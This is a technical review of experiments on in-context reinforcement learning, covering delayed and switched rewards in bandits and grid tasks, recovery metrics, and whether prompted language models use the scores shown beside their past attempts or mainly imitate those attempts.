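No published experiment appears to have delayed the rewards shown to a trained in-context learner while changing nothing else. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tests "temporal credit assignment" by setting a discount factor to zero in training, without moving any rewards. It also finds that a shorter context sharply lowers reward in a three-armed bandit, but that result concerns memory.

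Ma and colleagues come closest with their Delayed-Bandit task. The agent makes 50 pulls, goes through an interruption of random actions and zero rewards, then makes 50 more pulls with the same arms. They trained models on UCB histories with a 50-step interruption and tested them with interruptions of 0, 50, 100 and 200 steps. An AD model with a 50-step context lost its earlier pulls from context and had to explore again. An AD model with a 300-step context handled the 50-step interruption but did much worse at 100 and 200, even though the whole history still fit in its context. Their own model, which compresses old history into a few memory entries, matched UCB at both of the longer interruptions.

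Every genuine reward in this task appears right after its pull, so the experiment tests memory, not credit assignment. The long-context model had probably never learned the codes for the later positions in its context, because the network learns a separate code for each position and its training histories were 150 steps long. Someone who saw only the drop in performance might instead blame the model's ability to learn across a delay.

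A proper test could use the version of Dark Room that gives the reward only once. One AD model would train on immediate rewards and another on delays of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 5 steps, with the delay fixed within each task. Both would then receive the same random-policy contexts, each with at least two rewarded episodes, and the experimenter would count visits to the true goal and to the cell where the last reward appeared. The most important test is a delay of three steps, which neither model saw in training. Training on varied delays means the model has to infer the new delay from the context, whereas a model trained only on three-step delays could pass by returning to wherever it was three steps before the reward, which is just a longer copying rule.

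A bandit would allow a finer measurement, similar to one psychologists have made on people. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) tested how many earlier actions a single reward reinforces, and found clear signs that it reinforces more than the last one. For a model, the experimenter could fill a context with pulls of ten arms and rewards that come three pulls late, then change one displayed reward from 0 to 1. If the last four pulls up to that reward were of four different arms, the change in each arm's probability would show how the model divides the credit. The arm beside the 1 should gain the most probability if the model treats rewards as immediate, but if it has inferred the delay, the arm from three pulls earlier should.

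## Changing what is rewarded partway through

When the task changes partway through, every reward is true and arrives on time, but the older ones come from a task that no longer exists. A model that learns from reward should then give up behaviour that is no longer rewarded. The experimenter changes the environment without altering the record of past rewards, unlike when relabelling a past history with another goal. The rewards shown to the model therefore always match the rewards used to score it.

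The test can show different things depending on when the rewards change. Changing them between training and test can show whether the model has only memorised which actions are usually rewarded. If they change between episodes or within one, the context still contains outdated rewards, and the model has to act well despite them.

### A change between training and test

Laskin and colleagues ran a test of this kind, which they call the Adversarial Bandit, although it involves no adversary. Each run has 10 arms and 100 pulls. The better rewards are on odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and on even-numbered arms 95% of the time in the test. The team compared an AD model trained on UCB histories against an ED model and RL².

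On tasks like those in training, AD and RL² both learned reliably. ED did better than guessing but did not learn reliably. After the switch to even arms, only AD still learned, and it did nearly as well as UCB itself. The paper shows the scores in a chart but does not give exact values in the text. RL² normally uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, and using a transformer instead generally did not help. The difference between AD and RL² therefore probably comes from how they were trained, not from the type of network.

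The result rules out a fixed preference for odd arms, which would succeed in at most 5% of the test tasks if each task has one good arm. But a weaker preference needn't have prevented success. With one good arm per task, a learner that knew the training frequencies would start by giving each odd arm a 19% chance of being the good one and each even arm a 1% chance. If the good arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%, each reward from an even arm multiplies its odds relative to any odd arm by 9, so two rewards are enough to overcome the 19-to-1 disadvantage. An ideal learner would therefore recover quickly if it tried the even arms. RL² may have stopped trying them, since an even arm was the better choice in only one training task in twenty.

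AD had an advantage here because its source algorithm was UCB, which pulls every arm once before it repeats any and bases its next choice only on the pulls and payouts so far. A model that predicts UCB perfectly from a complete history doesn't need the odd-even pattern. The training histories also included pulls of even arms in tasks where an odd arm was best.

The success is therefore good evidence that AD copied part of UCB's behaviour, but that part could be small. A simpler rule, such as "try each arm, then return to the one that gave the highest rewards", might also pass the test. One in twenty training tasks already had its better rewards under even arms, so the test only changed how common such tasks were. The task also stayed fixed within each test run, so the rewards in the context never went out of date and the model never had to abandon a good arm it had found.

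A model that uses reward can still fail after a change like this. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to maximise reward on two-armed bandits, much as RL² does. In some of these bandits the payout rates were linked: if one arm paid with probability $p$, the other paid with probability $1-p$. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent ones. The linked-arm networks had learned that a payout from one arm is evidence against the other, which is wrong when the arms are independent. They still depended entirely on reward, because their performance fell to chance when the team withheld the reward input.

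### A new map after thirty episodes

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, changed the task while the model was in use. They used Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model they had fine-tuned to estimate the value of each move from the history in its context, without access to the map.

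After 30 episodes, the researchers switched to a different map without telling the model. The average return over 50 repetitions dropped at the switch and then rose almost to its earlier level. They conclude that the model prioritized recent experience and disregarded what it had learned about the old map.

The model did recover, but the test does not isolate the effect of reward. The new map had different holes and a different size, start and goal. The first observation after the switch shows the new starting tile, and the change of size shows up as soon as the agent moves. If the tiles are numbered row by row, one step down from tile 0 leads to tile 3 on a map three tiles wide and to tile 5 on a map five tiles wide. The model probably needed reward to find the new goal, but the change in its observations could have made it abandon the old route.

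Its training had also prepared it for changes like this one. Rentschler and Roberts switched maps every 20 to 40 episodes in the training data so that the model could practise adapting. A model could learn from this when to expect a switch, and start searching again at about the right time whatever its rewards. A switch after 30 episodes falls in the middle of that range. Switching after 10 or 60 episodes would test whether the model relies on timing. So would a run with no switch, in which a model that relied on timing would get worse even though the map hadn't changed.

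Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the order of the training episodes for each map, so the training data contained no record of an agent improving that the model could replay. They did help the model explore, however. It tended to settle into poor routes and repeat them, so in each evaluation they replaced all of its actions with random ones at first, then gradually fewer over the first 20 episodes. It isn't clear whether the random actions resumed after the switch. If they did, the model didn't do all of the searching for the new goal itself.

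A cleaner version would change only the reward. The map could have two tiles that end the episode, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. After 30 episodes, the experimenter swaps the two rewards. The start, the holes and the effect of every move stay the same, so the missing reward is the only sign of the change. Run and Ding recommend reward switches of this kind because a model can't pass them by recognising the task from its observations.

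### When old rewards drop out of the context

Even if only the reward changes, a model can recover without learning that its old behaviour has stopped working. For example, a Dark Room model might have a context of 60 steps, which holds three episodes of 20 steps. After the model has visited the same goal in every episode, the experimenter moves the goal to another cell.

Suppose the model uses the goal-copying rule. In the first three episodes after the change, it goes to the old goal, because the last reward in its context appeared there, and earns nothing. By the start of the fourth episode, the old rewards have all dropped out of the context. With no reward to copy, the model wanders until it finds the new goal and then keeps going there. Its return falls to zero for three episodes and then climbs, as it might for a slow learner. But the model recovered because its context was too short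 to still hold the old rewards, and the failures at the old goal had no effect on its behaviour.

A fixed-context test can separate this from real updating. The experimenter records three episodes in which the agent walks to a cell G and stays there, and prepares three versions of the context:

| Context | Goal-copying rule | Model that updates | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| G pays in all three episodes | Goes to G | Goes to G | Goes to G |
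| G pays in the first two and gives 0 in the third | Goes to G | Searches elsewhere | Goes to G |
| The first two episodes are unrewarded wandering away from G, and G gives 0 in the third | Wanders | Searches elsewhere | Goes to G |

The first two contexts have identical paths and differ only in the rewards of the last episode. A model that updates should stop heading for G as soon as G is no longer rewarded, even while the old rewards are still in its context. In the third context, only the imitator still heads for G, because the latest path led there. All three contexts are 60 steps long, so differences in length can't explain the results.

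Run and Ding propose a similar test in which the amount of new evidence stays fixed and the amount of old evidence varies. If recovery takes longer as the amount of old evidence grows, the old evidence is outweighing the new. They also suggest comparing the full context with one that starts exactly at the change, which shows how well the model could do if it ignored everything before the change. Some experiments clear the context whenever the task changes, but this removes the old evidence and so tests only how fast the model learns a new task.

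A failure in this test should be interpreted as cautiously as a failure with delayed rewards. If every AD training history had a fixed goal, the training data contains no case where a rewarded cell stops giving reward. No training task fits the second context, so even a perfectly distilled model could do anything there. Training a second model on histories with moving goals would show whether the problem lies in the training data.

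Rentschler and Roberts do not give the context length in their Frozen Lake tests, so it is hard to say how much the loss of old episodes contributed. They trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), which usually held more than one set of 20 to 40 episodes. A context of that length would keep most or all of the old map's episodes for roughly ten episodes after the switch, so a recovery within that time would be hard to attribute to their loss.

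### Why a good learner may switch slowly

The opposite mistake is to take slow switching as a sign that a model ignores reward. Suppose a model has pulled one arm of a bandit 50 times, received 45 payouts, and never tried the other arm. The first arm's payout rate then falls from 90% to 10%. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, which assumes that payout rates never change, values the untried arm at 0.5 and the familiar one at $46/52 = 0.885$. After $m$ more pulls at the new rate, its estimate for the familiar arm is on average

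$$\frac{46 + 0.1m}{52 + m},$$

which reaches 0.5 only when $m = 50$. If the learner always picks the arm with the higher estimate, it will make about 50 bad pulls before it tries the other arm. An experimenter who stopped after 30 would see a model that keeps choosing a failing arm, although every missing payout had lowered its estimate by the correct amount.

The delay before this kind of learner switches depends on how long the old payout rate lasted. When the rate drops from 90% to 10%, the learner needs about as many new pulls as it made before the change, so 10 pulls at the old rate lead to a delay of about 10, and 100 lead to a delay of about 100. The experimenter can use this pattern to recognise it, because an imitator would not switch at all, and a model that switches only once old rewards drop out of its context would take about as long after 60 old pulls as after 600.

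The limited context also speeds up the Bayesian learner's recovery. If the context holds 60 pulls, 54 of them rewarded, each new pull pushes out an old one. The estimate after $m$ new pulls is then $(55 - 0.8m)/62$, which reaches 0.5 at $m = 30$. With unlimited memory, the learner would need 60 new pulls. Recovery with a limited context therefore comes partly from new evidence and partly from the loss of old evidence.

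Thompson sampling also explores, picking the untried arm with a probability of 1 minus the familiar arm's estimate. That probability is 11.5% at the moment of the change and about 24% after ten bad pulls, so it would probably discover the better arm long before the 50th bad pull. The fairest comparison for a distilled model is therefore its own source algorithm, run with the same change at the same point.

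### Learning rates that follow the environment

A learner that expects change should give recent rewards more weight. The simplest way to do this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from research on animal learning. After each reward $r$ it updates the arm's value by

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $V$ starts at 0.9 and the arm begins to pay 10%, a learning rate of 0.5 brings the average value down to 0.5 after a single pull, and a rate of 0.1 takes it below 0.5 after seven. The Bayesian learner in the 50-pull example follows the same rule, but with a learning rate of $1/53$ at the change and less with every pull after it. It switches slowly because it treats the task as fixed.

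Wang and colleagues tested whether a network can adjust this rate by itself. They trained a recurrent network on two-armed bandits with payout rates $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ changed slowly within some episodes and quickly within others. The network's inputs were its last action, the last reward and the time step, so the rewards were its only evidence of how fast $p$ was changing. Episodes lasted 100 steps according to the paper's text, but 150 according to its table of settings.

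With its weights fixed, the network had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla-Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate (0.5). The comparison somewhat favored the network, because UCB is designed for fixed payout rates and the Thompson sampler, though it allowed for change, assumed the same speed of change in every episode.

The network's choices are more informative than its score. Wang and colleagues fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to blocks of ten episodes and found that a separate learning rate for each block described the choices better than a single rate. The estimated rate was higher when payouts changed quickly. The same analysis correctly found one fixed rate for a real Rescorla-Wagner learner, so the difference was not an artifact of the method. The fit improved further when the model allowed for some choices unrelated to value, which suggests that the network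 followed a procedure similar to the Rescorla-Wagner rule but not identical to it.

This is stronger evidence of learning from reward than a fast switch would be. A very simple rule, "stay after a payout, switch after a miss", usually recovers within a pull or two when an arm that pays out 90% of the time swaps places with one that pays out 10% of the time. It also earns 0.82 per pull when nothing changes, compared with 0.90 for always choosing the better arm. But the rule uses only the last outcome, so it reacts to a miss in the same way however fast the task is changing, whereas the network's reaction also depended on earlier rewards. Old steps dropping out of the context can't explain the network's recovery either, because a recurrent network doesn't keep a list of past steps and has to learn what to forget.

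Wang and colleagues trained their network on changing payouts, so their result shows what such training can produce. A transformer distilled from an algorithm that treats tasks as fixed might behave differently.

Neuroscientists have similarly separated slow from fast learning in animals. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* describes mice that practised a task with reversing rewards over many sessions and gradually became better at learning within a session. This improvement required a form of synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Expert mice could still learn from trial to trial without this plasticity, much as a trained network can adapt with its weights fixed.

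### Measuring the recovery

Describing performance as falling and then recovering leaves out how long the recovery took and how much reward it cost. Run and Ding define the recovery time as the smallest number of episodes $k$ after the change for which

$$\bar J_k \ge \alpha\,\bar J^{*}_k.$$

Here $\bar J_k$ is the agent's average return over $w$ episodes, starting $k$ episodes after the change. $\bar J^{*}_k$ is the same average for an agent that knows the current task, and $\alpha$ is now the fraction of $\bar J^{*}_k$ that counts as recovery. Suppose a Dark Room agent that knows the new goal earns 16 per episode, and the model earns 0, 0, 2, 15, 14, 16 and 15 in the seven episodes after the change. With $w = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the model's average has to reach 14.4. It first does so over the episodes that earn 15, 14 and 16, which start three episodes after the change, so the recovery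 time is three episodes. If the context also holds three episodes, the experimenter should suspect that the model recovered only because the old rewards had left the context.

The total return over those seven episodes is 62, compared with 112 for the agent that knows the goal. The difference of 50 is the dynamic regret, which measures the loss against the best behaviour at each moment. Ordinary regret often compares the agent with the best single action over the whole run, which can hide a complete failure to adapt. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 on 90% of pulls for the first 50 pulls and on 10% for the next 50, while arm B does the reverse. Either arm yields 50 on average over the whole run, so an agent that never leaves A has no regret against the best single arm. An agent that switches at the right moment collects 90 on average, so the dynamic regret of staying with A is 40.

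Run and Ding also define stale-context sensitivity, the drop in return when the experimenter adds outdated evidence to a context that already contains enough current evidence. If a model gets a return of 15 with current episodes alone and 6 when old ones are added, its sensitivity is 9. A value of 0 could mean that the model handles old evidence well or that it ignores its context entirely, so the experimenter also needs a run without context to tell these apart.

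A model might also score well on all these measures by forgetting everything as soon as its reward drops. To detect this, Run and Ding recommend bringing the old task back. In Dark Room, the goal could move from one cell to another and then back. If episodes from the first phase are still in the context, a model that uses them should check the first cell before searching the rest of the room.

### What a transformer can do in principle

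Slow adaptation is not built into the transformer. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer with fixed weights can come close to the best possible dynamic regret in a changing task. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound over $T$ steps is

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

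where $J$ is now 1 plus the number of changes, and $\Delta$ is the total amount by which the rewards change. The first term suits a few sudden changes and the second suits slow drift. With a single change, a run four times as long at most doubles the bound, so the average loss per step shrinks. For LinUCB, a version of UCB for actions described by several numbers, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to $T$.

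Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate MASTER, an algorithm designed for changing tasks. MASTER runs copies of an ordinary learner on recent stretches of data of different lengths, tests whether rewards have shifted, and restarts if so. They show that a transformer's layers can approximate each of these operations, and that training on enough examples of MASTER's choices produces a model with nearly the same regret.

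The theorem requires the number of training runs to grow at least as fast as $T^3 \log T$ and the approximation error to be below $T^{-3}$. Ignoring constants, a run of $T = 200$ steps would need about 42 million training runs, and the hidden layers in the proof would be more than ten billion units wide. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models readily meet their requirements for data and size, but this seems wrong for layers that wide. The theorem is better read as showing that the architecture does not prevent adaptation.

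It also suggests that a distilled model will adapt about as well as its source algorithm. If a model trained on LinUCB histories were slow to leave an arm that had stopped giving rewards, it would be copying LinUCB correctly.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model, a 16-layer GPT-2, on bandits with ten actions. The model matched and sometimes beat LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the MASTER versions of both. In one condition, rewards rose from between 0 and 1 to between 3 and 4 for two periods of about 50 steps. If the rise applied equally to every action, as it appears to have, the best action stayed the same and a model could do well without adapting to the change.

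The other condition actually reversed the rewards. It multiplied each one by $\cos(2\pi bt)$, so the best action became the worst each time the cosine changed sign. With $b = 0.025$, this happened every 20 steps, or ten times in a 200-step run. The model had trained on values of $b$ from 0.005 to 0.02, so this frequency was new to it. But the reversals were regular, and every run began at the same point in the cycle. After a few rewards, a model could infer the frequency and predict the next reversal without waiting for its rewards to fall. Reversals at irregular times would prevent this.

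## A worked case: language models shown their past attempts and scores

Most of the models discussed so far were trained on recordings of other agents, but a prompted language model has had no such training. The experimenter describes a task, shows the model its earlier answers with their scores and asks for another. Over many rounds the answers often get better, and two studies disagree about why. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reward Is Enough* that the models carry out reinforcement learning as they answer. Kwon and colleagues conclude in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (previously titled *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*) that the models mainly imitate the attempts in the prompt and that the scores hardly matter.

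### Fifty attempts at the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Song and colleagues gave 100 of these problems to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which wrote out its solutions step by step. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 used a different prompt to rate each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. The prompt for the next attempt contained the earlier attempts, with the word "Reward" and the rating after each step. The model therefore had only its own ratings to learn from, and a separate program checked the answers only for the final results.

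The prompt also included instructions for using this record. The exploration instruction was to give an answer unlike all the earlier ones, and the exploitation instruction was to give the best answer based on the attempts with the highest rewards. One version of the method alternated between these instructions, and another let the model choose. After 50 rounds, the alternating version had solved 90% of the problems and the other version 84%. Taking the best of 50 independent answers (Best-of-N) solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model comments on its attempts in words, solved 47% and 44%.

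These percentages are running maxima, so a problem counts as solved if any attempt so far has solved it. This measure favours variety. Suppose one model always repeats the same answers and is right on half the problems, while another tries something new each time and has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt. After 50 attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second reaches $1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$, although its typical answer is far worse.

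GPT-4.1 seems to produce too little variety on its own. A single step-by-step answer solved 6% of the problems. If every problem had the same 6% chance of being solved, 50 independent answers would solve about 95% of them. Best-of-N solved only 49%, which suggests that the model fails on many problems in much the same way every time. An instruction to try something different could help with those problems even if the model ignored the rewards.

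Song and colleagues tested whether the gain came from telling the model to vary its answers. When they asked for a different answer each time without showing any rewards, the running maximum was much lower. When they showed rewards but gave only the exploitation instruction, the model did about as well as with the full method. So the instruction to vary answers can't explain the whole gain.

Another test kept the method but set all rewards to zero, and GPT-4.1's performance dropped. This is evidence that the displayed rewards affect its answers. But on this scale, a 0 means that 24 is impossible to reach. The altered prompts therefore labeled every past step as hopeless, including the good ones, and the model had no highest reward to build on when instructed to exploit. The drop could come from losing useful information or from receiving misleading information.

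Inverting the ratings would help here, but none of the five ablations inverts or shuffles the rewards.

Song and colleagues also used ScienceWorld, a text-based environment where the agent does elementary science experiments by typing commands and the environment supplies the rewards. Their method outperformed the others by about 20%. Each record in the prompt included the rewards and whether the episode ended in success or failure, so setting the rewards to zero left some of the feedback in place unless the team also removed the final outcome.

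### Better evidence from the same study

Two of the other experiments don't depend on a running maximum. In one, a creative writing task, GPT-4.1 wrote four paragraphs that had to end with four given sentences, and each story was scored from 1 to 10 for coherence. A language model then compared the story from the 50th round with the highest-scoring of 50 independent stories, and preferred the 50th-round story 93.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore wrote better stories when it could see its history, but this doesn't show that the scores were responsible, since rereading 49 drafts might help even without scores.

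In the other experiment, a model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended. The score was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. Best-of-N and Reflexion soon stopped improving, while the reward-based method kept improving over 200 rounds. The model could not have memorised these abstracts, so the task is closer to Dark Room, where only the reward reveals the goal. However, longer texts usually have higher ROUGE recall, so the experiment needs a fixed length to show that the model found the right words instead of writing more words.

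Song and colleagues describe their overall case as a duck test, in which behaving like a reinforcement learner is evidence of being one. The models increase their reward, balance exploration with exploitation, improve as the context grows, and do worse with a short context or without reward. Only the decline without reward bears directly on whether the models respond to reward. A model that merely imitated good attempts would also do worse with a short context, because it would have fewer of them to copy. The models also alternate visibly between exploring and exploiting, but this follows the alternating instructions they are given.

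They also claim that the method consistently beats Self-Refine and Reflexion across other models, but their results include exceptions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode solved 80% of the problems with the method and 83% with Self-Refine.

### True, flipped, random and missing rewards

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing comparisons on 40 tasks from ScienceWorld and 40 from each of two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In the Python tasks, an attempt is a whole program and its reward is the share of tests it passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, made 50 attempts at each Python task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The team ran everything with three random seeds.

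After each attempt, they wrote the true reward, an inverted reward, one drawn at random from the rewards that occurred, or no reward. A fifth run had no context. Including past attempts clearly improved the scores on all three benchmarks. Random or missing rewards gave almost the same curves as true ones. Inverted rewards lowered the curve slightly on the programming tasks, but it stayed well above the curve for the run without context. The team repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and found a similar pattern.

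They then compared the final scores task by task. Positive differences mean that true rewards did better.

| Benchmark | True minus random (95% interval) | True minus no reward (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, points | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |
| MBPP+, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| HumanEval+, scale of 0 to 1 | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |

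All six intervals include zero. Kwon and colleagues rightly avoid calling this proof of no effect, but they say that even the upper ends are a small fraction of the improvement over no context. That seems doubtful for MBPP+. In a separate experiment, the same model received ten attempts from the end of a full run and scored 0.245. If the final episodes here scored about the same, the gain from context can't exceed 0.245, and the MBPP+ interval's upper end, 0.098, is at least 40% of that gain. Narrowing the interval to 0.02 on either side by adding tasks alone would take about 490 tasks instead of 40.

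The table's paired tests leave out the most important comparison, which is between true and inverted rewards. Inversion was the strongest intervention and the one that visibly lowered the programming curves.

The choice of tasks may also have limited the effect of false rewards. A capable model can often determine whether a short program works by reading it. When it can, deleting the score removes little information, and the model may rely on its own reading rather than an inverted score. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a model that fails to read the rewards from one that reads them but follows its own preferences.

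### Fourteen cases out of 360

In a fixed-context version of the test, each context held five attempts. Kwon and colleagues ran it on six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with 30 problems from each programming benchmark. This gave 360 pairs of a model and a task, and they sorted these into three groups:

- In 213 pairs, the attempts with true rewards brought no improvement over the run without context.
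- In 133 pairs there was an improvement, but random or inverted rewards did at least as well as true ones. They call these reward-agnostic.
- In 14 pairs, true rewards beat no context, random rewards and inverted rewards. They call these reward-sensitive.

Only 14 of the 147 improvements, or 9.5%, therefore seemed to depend on the reward. That is fewer than we would expect if the rewards had no effect. In that case, if no two scores were ever equal, the three conditions would differ only by chance, and each would score highest a third of the time. The true condition's share rises when we count only the cases where it also beat the run without context, because this selects cases where it happened to score well. The share reaches a half if the context makes no difference either. So chance alone should have produced between 49 and 74 reward-sensitive cases.

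Unless true rewards did serious harm, ties must be the explanation, since they count as reward-agnostic. If true rewards came first in a third of the untied cases, the 14 cases where they came first would imply about 42 untied cases and 105 ties. Ties are plausible because each score averages only 15 answers, and a model often passes or fails a short problem every time. For example, if past attempts raise the success rate from 80% to 100% under all three kinds of reward, the pair counts as reward-agnostic. The rewards were clearly unnecessary in that case, but they also couldn't have raised the success rate above 100%.

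The five attempts may not have differed in reward either. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time produces five correct answers in a row 59% of the time, and the true rewards are then identical and provide no basis for favoring one attempt over another. The paper does not report how many contexts contained different rewards.

Another problem is that most pairs showed no improvement. If context had no effect and scores never tied, half of the pairs would improve by chance, and here 41% did. GPT-5-mini improved on 23 of 30 HumanEval+ problems, which is hard to explain by chance, and only one of these cases was reward-sensitive. But Llama-3.1-8B improved on only 3 of 30, so its results provide almost no evidence about why context helps.

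Kwon and colleagues also applied this classification to the runs in which attempts accumulated, and half of the improvements on MBPP+ were reward-sensitive. A half is within the range that chance would produce without ties, so this result can't show that most improvement doesn't need reward even on the most sensitive benchmark, as they conclude. It also isn't evidence that the model used the rewards. The classification would be more useful if it had a separate category for ties and required differences larger than the noise.

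### How often the model repeats an attempt

The study's most informative experiment measures what the model does with a particular attempt. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B a set $M$ of ten attempts at a programming task $q$, and calculated how much more likely the model was to write attempt $\tau$ because $\tau$ was in the prompt:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\}).$$

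Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the attempt, and the logarithms are averages per token. They did this for the attempts with the lowest and highest rewards. They also sampled 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt, ignoring superficial differences in the code. The table gives the results, including some conditions from the appendix.

| Condition | $\Delta$, worst attempt | $\Delta$, best attempt | Worst repeated | Best repeated |
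|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts shown | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| This attempt's reward inverted | 0.474 | 0.146 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| All rewards inverted | 0.494 | 0.151 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| True rewards, attempt placed last | 0.466 | 0.239 | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| True rewards, five extra copies | 0.433 | 0.250 | 3.5% | 22.8% |
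| True rewards, short thought first | 0.434 | 0.162 | 1.3% | 5.7% |

Showing the worst attempt without a reward raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. Adding the attempt's true reward reduced this increase by 0.056, and adding an inverted reward enlarged it by 0.058. Both changes are in the direction expected from reinforcement learning, but the larger is only 14% of the effect of showing the attempt without a reward.

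That 14% somewhat understates the effect of reward because it compares one kind of reward with no reward. The difference between a true and an inverted reward on the same attempt is 0.114, or 27% of 0.416. Inverting all ten rewards gives a difference of 0.134, or 32%, and changes the figure by 0.078 compared with no rewards, which is more than the 0.058 that Kwon and colleagues give as the maximum.

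Even so, the sign of the result supports their conclusion. A model that learned from low rewards should become less likely to repeat an attempt after seeing it fail. With true rewards, the worst attempt still became more likely, by 0.360 per token. Some of this increase may be harmless, because a model that fixes one bug in a program still repeats most of the program's text. But the model also repeated the whole structure of the failed program 2.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% when it saw no attempts. Setting every reward to zero or telling the model not to imitate the repeated failures barely changed this.

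Placing the best attempt last raised its repetition rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, several times the effect of any change in reward, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward. But placing the worst attempt last hardly changed its rate. Extra copies likewise raised the rate for the best attempt much more than for the worst. A model that only imitates should copy the last or most frequent attempt whether it is good or bad. This model copied mainly the good one, either because the code was better or because its reward was higher. Placing the best attempt last and labelling it as the worst would distinguish these explanations, but the study did not test this.

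The last row of the table deserves more discussion than the paper gives it. With true rewards, the model repeated the best attempt only slightly more often than the worst when it answered immediately, but more than four times as often when it wrote a short thought first. Reasoning about the record may make the model use the rewards more, although it could also just help the model recognise good code. Inverting the rewards in this condition would show which explanation is right.

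Small differences in the repetition rates call for caution because the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for them and its tables are sometimes inconsistent. For the best attempt with its own reward inverted, the main text gives a rate of 1.6% and the appendix gives 2.4%. This 0.8-point gap is about 40% of the largest effect of reward on these rates.

### Rewards in words, and damaged attempts

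The way the prompt expresses a reward also seems to matter. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". True words led to scores similar to those with true numbers. Inverted words led to clearly lower scores than true words, although inverting the numbers had made no visible difference. This gap is enough to show that the model used the words, even though performance with inverted words did not fall steadily from episode to episode. Kwon and colleagues argue from the lack of a steady fall that the influence of past attempts masks the effect of reward.

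Kwon and colleagues also tested what makes a past attempt useful. On MBPP, a context of ten real attempts from a full run gave an average score of 0.245. Reordering the lines of each program gave 0.243, and mixing lines from two programs gave 0.251, although most of the mixed programs no longer ran. Attempts at a different task gave 0.122. They conclude that the model relies on the attempts' surface form and relevance to the task, not on whether they are correct.

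This comparison leaves out the model's score with no past attempts in its context. If that score was also about 0.25, the relevant attempts had no effect, whether real or damaged, and the irrelevant ones lowered the score. In ScienceWorld, the model scored −43.0 when shown attempts at another task and −42.2 when shown real attempts from a full run, so relevance made almost no difference there. The negative averages mean that many episodes ended with the environment's penalty of −100 for a fatal mistake, which makes smaller improvements hard to detect.

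### When reward chooses the examples

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested rewards on a different kind of problem. The model receives a stream of short texts, such as questions to a bank, and must assign each to one of up to 150 categories. After each answer, it receives written feedback on whether the answer was right, but if the answer was wrong, the feedback doesn't give the correct category. Each text is new, so the model can't succeed by repeating an earlier answer to the same text.

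Rewards made a large difference in this setting. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the bank questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. When Monea and colleagues removed or inverted the rewards, the models hardly improved on their accuracy without context. Inverting only 10% of the rewards lowered accuracy much less. The models also learned when the team replaced the category names with meaningless labels such as "label_1043", which kept the models from guessing the right category from its name. On the task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8%, about the level of guessing, to 27.6%, but it learned nothing without rewards.

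However, much of this learning may have taken place outside the model. The most successful methods keep only correctly answered examples in the context, so the reward determines which examples the model sees. Every displayed reward is then the same, and a model that only imitates the examples will improve. When the context contained all the answers, right and wrong, the basic method did not learn effectively. Monea and colleagues describe the best methods as a combination of exploration, filtering and ordinary learning from examples.

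A method that shows the model a random selection of past answers gives better evidence. The model still learned to some extent when the selection included wrong answers with their rewards, but not when the rewards were missing. In that comparison, the model had to use the rewards to tell good examples from bad ones.

Kwon and colleagues' results are compatible with this. On their programming tasks, showing a model the highest-scoring past attempts worked better than showing it the lowest-scoring ones. Reward can therefore be useful for choosing which attempts to show a model, even if the model makes little use of the scores beside them.

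### What could reconcile the studies

No one appears to have published a reply to Kwon and colleagues yet. Their experiments differ from the earlier ones in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for the main tasks | Mainly Qwen-3.5-9B; six models with fixed attempts |
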